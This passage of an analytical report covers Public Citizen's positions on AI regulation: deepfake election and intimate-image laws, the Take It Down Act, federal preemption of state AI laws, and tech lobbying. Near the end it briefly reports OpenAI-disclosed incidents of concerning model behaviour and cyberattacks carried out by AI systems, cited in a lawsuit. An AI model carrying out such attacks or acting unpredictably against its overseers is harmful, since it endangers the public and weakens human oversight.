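X has also sued Minnesota. It argued that the ban is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, but a judge rejected that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In December 2025 she found that X had not shown that the ban could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. None of these decisions settles whether the ban is constitutional. Minnesota has done better than California and Hawaii so far largely because its opponents were late or had trouble showing that the ban affected them.

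### Whether the model law would survive

Public Citizen answers the free speech objection mostly through the design of its model law, which avoids several of the faults that the judges found. Beller emphasised in the Alaska slides that the group wants disclosure rather than a ban and that satire stays protected. The group had also told the FEC that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

| | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Public Citizen's model law |
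|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or intent | "Reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects | Reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
| Does a label make it legal? | Only for satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Yes, with very large text | Yes, with easily readable text |
| Satire | Needs a label | No separate exemption | Exempt without a label |
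| Who can go to court | Almost any recipient, and the government | The person shown, candidates, voter groups and the government | The candidate shown; an agency can impose fines |

The model law would still probably fail before either judge. It singles out speech about candidates and parties, so strict scrutiny would apply, and Park's reasoning about compelled labels fits it closely. It doesn't require proof that a fake misled anyone or did any damage, so it falls outside fraud and defamation. It also uses the phrase "digital technology", which Park thought could cover almost any edit to an image. The satire exemption helps, but people have mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, so a humorist could not be sure that a court would recognize their work as satire.

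It would hold up better against a vagueness challenge, because it doesn't ask anyone to predict how a fake will affect a candidate's chances. Other judges may also disagree with these two, since district court rulings don't bind them. California argued that courts should review a labeling requirement for deepfakes under the more lenient test they use for campaign finance disclosures. Mendez rejected this argument, but an appeals court might accept it.

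A safer law would cover only lies about voting procedures or fakes that actually interfere with voters, as Mendez suggested. It could apply to robocalls like the ones in New Hampshire, but it would leave out most of what Public Citizen wants to stop, such as a fake video of a candidate admitting to a bribe.

### Enforcement so far

Penalties vary widely. New Mexico fines violators $1,000 per violation, Colorado fines distributors 10% of what they spent promoting the deepfake, and Texas allows up to a year in prison, according to testimony by Kuckuk (2025) to Vermont legislators.

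There is little sign of states using these powers. In the clearest example, a political action committee in Montana was accused of breaking the state's new law. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge ruled in the committee's favour in September 2026 and found that the law violated the First Amendment. The ruling came after the Conference's August count, so the figure of 29 may already be too high.

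There doesn't seem to be good evidence on whether the laws deter anyone. Campaigns and groups spent heavily on AI-generated ads in 2026, but most states allow labelled deepfakes, so spending could rise even if everyone obeyed the law. A better test would compare how often deceptive ads go unlabelled in states with and without these laws.

### The spread of laws on intimate deepfakes

Public Citizen has a separate model law on intimate deepfakes. Its definition, in *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*, depends on consent rather than motive. The *Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act*, a model law from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators and businesses, requires an intent to cause harm. The consent test is probably easier to enforce, because a student who shares a fake nude of a classmate might claim to have meant it as a joke.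 Such bills may pass so easily partly because groups as different as these both wrote model laws.

Beller called intimate deepfakes a threat to "everyone from A-list celebrities to middle schoolers" when Public Citizen launched its tracker and model law. According to estimates in her Alaska slides, intimate deepfakes make up about 98% of all deepfakes, and about 99% of the victims are women. A Senate Commerce Committee summary said they make up as much as 95% of deepfake videos online.

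Beller's slides, from early 2025, listed 30 states with laws on intimate deepfakes and another that had just passed one. In October 2025 Public Citizen's *Tracker* of intimate deepfake bills listed enacted laws in 46 states. The laws in Mississippi and West Virginia protected only minors. Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had no law.

### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It covers genuine intimate images as well as deepfakes, and people who publish them without consent can face criminal penalties. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images on request:

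1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform has 48 hours after a valid notice to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
3. If the platform doesn't comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against it, as Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* explained.

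In Public Citizen's May 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee, Branch praised the Senate for passing the act. He also pointed out its main gap, which is that victims can't sue under it. If a platform ignores a notice, the victim has to hope the FTC acts or turn to state law. Branch used this gap to argue that Congress should leave state deepfake laws alone, at a time when some senators wanted to suspend state AI rules for ten years.

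The removal duty could also lead platforms to delete lawful images. A platform may struggle to tell within 48 hours whether an image is intimate or whether the person consented. It is safe from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith but risks FTC action if it leaves up an unlawful one, so it has good reason to delete whenever it is unsure. Someone could abuse this by sending a false notice about lawful art or news photographs. Branch's statement doesn't cover this risk, and it isn't clear how often platforms remove lawful images this way.

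Early complaints have been that platforms do too little. In the summer of 2026, advocates told Axios that removal processes were inconsistent and that they expected strong enforcement to require lawsuits. These complaints are weak evidence that wrongful removals are rare, because victims' advocates are more likely to notice images that stay up than lawful ones that are taken down.

### Why consent changes the legal case

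An intimate deepfake harms the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labeling it, correcting the record or teaching people to spot fakes does little to help. The last two were among the less restrictive options that courts suggested for election deepfakes. The state also only has to determine whether the person agreed, not whether a political message is misleading or how it will affect voters. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said laws on intimate deepfakes are probably much easier to defend than California's election law, which restricted protected political speech.

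Consent is a poor test for election deepfakes. Few politicians would agree to appear in an opponent's parody, so a consent rule would let them block such parodies. Minnesota's election ban already has this problem. Hawaii may face it too, because after losing in court the state passed a law against using deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

Courts can still block laws on intimate deepfakes, especially laws that target the companies that make the tools. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Legislators voted for the ban 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. A district judge twice refused to block the ban, the second time counting the company's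 delay against it. But in October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order probably has little bearing on the more common laws, which punish the person who makes or shares the image.

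## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws

Congress could override the AI laws of all fifty states at once, whereas a court ruling usually affects one state's law. Some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws several times since May 2025, and President Trump has also tried, by executive order. Public Citizen has opposed each attempt.

### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, a provision that became known as the moratorium. It had a narrow exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It also exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology.

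Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, left the criminal exemption out of his version of the moratorium. Under his version, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws would lose federal broadband money. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* described confusion over whether this condition applied to the whole $42 billion programme or only to a $500 million allocation.

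On 30 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child protection and artists' voices. The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), Branch called the new text "a clever Trojan horse". He probably went too far in claiming that it would undermine every state consumer protection law, since courts could have read "undue" narrowly. But a state might have hesitated to enforce a law until courts had ruled.

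Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on 1 July. By then, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

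Fewer senators oppose preemption than voted for the amendment. Even Cruz voted for it after the compromise collapsed, and by September he was promising that the moratorium would return.

### Public Citizen's case against it

Branch and Beller voiced the group's opposition, rather than Gilbert. Gilbert's closest comment came in May 2024, when Public Citizen and four other organisations asked senators to put strong safeguards into a planned package of AI bills. In Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, she said that unchecked AI "poses an existential threat to consumers, workers, and our democracy". This supports having rules but leaves open whether Congress or the states should write them.

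Branch made Public Citizen's fullest argument in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a statement to a House subcommittee on 21 May 2025. He argued that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with: "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." He said that under preemption, existing protections would lapse and states could not respond to new harms. He compared this with social media, where Congress put off acting for years and states were also slow to act.

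In Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, Beller said that a ten-year break from regulating such a fast-improving technology would be "laughable if it weren't so appalling". She was supporting a letter from 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats.

The argument that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with has held up well, because Congress still hasn't passed a general AI law. But Branch overstated it when he wrote that Congress had "failed to enact even the most basic protections", since Trump had signed the Take It Down Act two days earlier. Branch also said that victims of deepfake pornography would have "no meaningful path to accountability" under the moratorium. The new act gave victims some recourse, though they would have lost the right to sue under state AI laws.

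In June the group released a preliminary list of a little over 200 state measures threatened by the moratorium. Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* highlighted examples from Republican-led states such as Utah and Tennessee, and said the moratorium would void the laws on the list. That overstated the effect of the Senate version, under which a state could have kept its laws by giving up the broadband money. It was also uncertain which laws the moratorium covered. Another opponent, Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated over a dozen laws from "likely" to "unlikely" to be blocked, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State AI Laws Likeliest to Be Blocked by a Moratorium*.

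### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains one AI model and offers it everywhere. If states make conflicting rules, it has to follow the strictest ones, build different versions or stay out of some states. California's legislature can end up deciding what people in Ohio may use, even though they have no vote in California. Large companies can pay lawyers to help them comply with fifty sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. Supporters of federal limits also fear that delays would help Chinese companies catch up.

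PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Amazon and Google asked for federal rules on these grounds. The moratorium's supporters included a Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. He had signed his state's broad AI law with reservations and then urged legislators to revise it.

Branch replied that AI companies were thriving under state laws, and cited valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and $61.5 billion for Anthropic. This is weak evidence because Colorado's law had not taken effect, and the valuations of the largest companies are a poor guide to how start-ups that struggle with compliance are doing. He also called the race with China "manufactured" and said there was no evidence that consumer protection and competitiveness were incompatible. That may be true in general, but particular laws could still be costly.

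Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic legislator in Michigan, gave a better answer in Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*. She said states were mostly banning the same few things, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI used to deceive voters. A company that avoids these would have little trouble in most states. But the details vary, as with labels on election deepfakes, and broad laws like Colorado's cover much more.

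Supporters also disputed that the moratorium would leave AI unregulated. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that general consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software made the selection. This is a good reply to a coalition letter that Public Citizen signed in May 2025. As quoted by Demand Progress, which campaigns against preemption, the letter said that civil rights protections "would be invalidated". The moratorium would have affected protections written specifically for AI, but not civil rights law in general.

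### Whether general law would be enough

The main disagreement is whether general law, plus a federal standard Congress might write later, would protect people as well as specific state laws do. Four of the laws on Public Citizen's list suggest where general law would fall short.

| State law | What it does | What general law would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Makes government agencies disclose when AI is used in decisions that affect a person's life | People could challenge an unfair decision but might not know AI was involved |
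| North Dakota | Requires a human to review insurers' decisions on approving treatment | An insurer could leave the decision to software |
| Tennessee | Protects musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices | Fraud law covers a scam call but not every imitation in a song |
| Utah | Sets safeguards for AI in areas such as health care and mental health chatbots | Consumer law bans deception but may not require specific safeguards |

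General law works best when the harm is familiar and the victim knows about it. It works less well when a state has created a new duty, such as disclosure or human review. It also leaves a gap for election deepfakes, at least on the FEC Republicans' reading of federal law.

A future federal standard is harder to rely on. The moratorium might even have made one less likely, because AI companies' main gain from a federal law would probably be getting rid of state laws. If Congress had given them that first, they would have had less reason to accept new federal rules.

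Strong federal rules would not necessarily end the argument. Public Citizen wants them to be a floor that states can exceed, so companies could still face many different regimes. Supporters of a single standard want a ceiling for that reason. One possible compromise would displace state laws only on subjects that the federal rules cover. The Center for American Progress, which asked that any preemption come with enforceable federal protections, seemed more open to this than Branch, who told the House to reject any bill that included preemption. His case was convincing against the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules, but it is less clearly right about a bill that includes them.

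### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans dropped their attempt to put preemption into the defence bill in early December 2025. On December 10, Branch told a House committee that they had turned to "stealth" after their open attempts failed. He cited a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. He treated the result as a rejection of the moratorium, but someone who wants rules could prefer federal ones.

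Branch also attacked a leaked draft of an executive order. Trump signed the final version the next day. According to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), an analysis by a corporate law firm, he gave federal officials several instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
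- The Commerce Department must declare states with disfavoured AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The FCC must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law displaces state rules that change an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- Trump's advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress that leaves certain state laws alone, including those on child safety.

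Gibson Dunn expected little of this to work and advised companies to keep obeying state laws. The firm found no federal law that clearly displaced the most important state AI laws. The Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden trade between states too heavily, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023. So the complaint about fifty regimes may be weak in court even if it is a good reason for Congress to act. The firm also thought the money, about $20 billion for all the states combined, was too little to sway many of them, especially California.

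Weissman reached much the same view in Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*. He called the order "mostly bluster" because a president alone can't preempt state law. This view is fairly convincing because a corporate law firm and a critic of corporations share it. The order could still discourage a small state from passing a law it might have to defend in court.

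### Preemption efforts in 2026

Trump then proposed a policy framework for Congress. Weissman said it would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all", with one narrow exception, according to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated their own bill. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter that named a Massachusetts law on intimate deepfakes among those at risk. By June Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Public Citizen and more than 130 other groups asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, which they described as a federal ban on state AI regulation, according to Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Trahan's involvement makes it harder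 to describe preemption as simply a Republican strategy, as Branch had done in December.

Companies have meanwhile attacked state laws one at a time in court, as X and xAI have done in Minnesota.

Congress had still not regulated AI when Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. Another moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules now looks unlikely, but a deal that combines federal rules with some preemption is still possible.

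### Does corporate money drive preemption?

Gilbert and Weissman have listed AI corporations among the industries that spend heavily on elections. Public Citizen says preemption is happening because technology companies are paying for it. "Everyone should understand why this is happening," Weissman said of the executive order, pointing to at least $1.1 billion in spending.

That figure comes from *Robo-Trump*, Claypool's (2025) report for the group. He added up $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors during the 2024 election cycle and most of 2025, $314 million in lobbying by technology companies in the first nine months of 2025, and $48.6 million for Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom.

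The industry has a lot of money in politics, but the total doesn't show how much of it was meant to block state AI laws. Elon Musk alone gave $351 million, and he had many other reasons to support Trump. Without him, the share from donors who lean Republican falls from 74% to about 52%. About $103 million came from donors who lean Democratic. The lobbying figure covers everything these companies lobby on, and the ballroom money includes $22 million that Google is paying to settle a lawsuit by Trump.

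When Branch testified that December, he described the political spending as more corporate and more Republican than Claypool had. He attributed the $764.5 million to "large tech or electronic companies", although Claypool had counted individual executives and investors, and he put the Republican share at over 75%.

Public Citizen's other prominent statistic is that one in four federal lobbyists works on AI. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people who had reported such work at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

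The report counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else. The disclosures also don't show which side a lobbyist took on preemption. Corporate clients accounted for 82% of the hirings, but they included hospitals, film companies and retailers, many of which may only have wanted to know how AI rules would affect them. The search could also miss lobbyists who described their work in other words. The report is good evidence that Congress hears far more from businesses than from advocacy groups, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim it makes, that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

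Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not fit the theory neatly. He opposed the moratorium in a 2025 newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so fast and Congress had no clear plan. Branch made a similar argument, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted Amodei directly above Public Citizen. Claypool's report nevertheless includes Anthropic's $50,000 among the inauguration and ballroom donations. The companies have also split over state laws. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI were backing opposing AI bills in Illinois.

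Amodei's position shows that AI companies don't all want the same thing. It doesn't disprove the theory, though, since he objected to a moratorium without a federal plan and might accept preemption with one. Weissman's better argument is that the industry has a reason to want decisions made in Washington, where it has more power than in the states. But he exaggerated when he said it had a "headlock" on the federal government. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025 despite all the spending, although the industry has had more success with the White House.

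### A harder line in 2026

Public Citizen became more hostile to AI companies over the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI and asking the government for more investment and cooperation. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch called the companies' hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting", saying they had let dangerous systems loose while lobbying against safeguards. He argued that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified binding rules and independent oversight.

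This last argument is strong. The charge of hypocrisy is less fair to Anthropic, which Branch named alongside the others even though its chief executive had opposed the moratorium.

In September, after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, Public Citizen's *Big Tech’s Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation* called for civil and criminal investigations.

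On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. This is a large change from May 2025, when Branch told the House that "Public Citizen supports innovation" and asked for labels, audits and civil rights protections.

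The plaintiffs say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They point to cyberattacks by AI systems and to the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Even if a judge accepts this, the plaintiffs would still be far from winning a halt to all new models at five companies. Some of the companies' chief executives have said they support slowing development, which may help the plaintiffs show that the danger is real, but it isn't an admission that the companies broke the law.

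The lawsuit also complicates Public Citizen's case on preemption. It relies on a general business law rather than one written for AI, so a victory would support Chilson's argument that such laws can deal with AI's harms. It would also let one California judge decide whether five companies can release new models, which is close to what supporters of a national standard fear.
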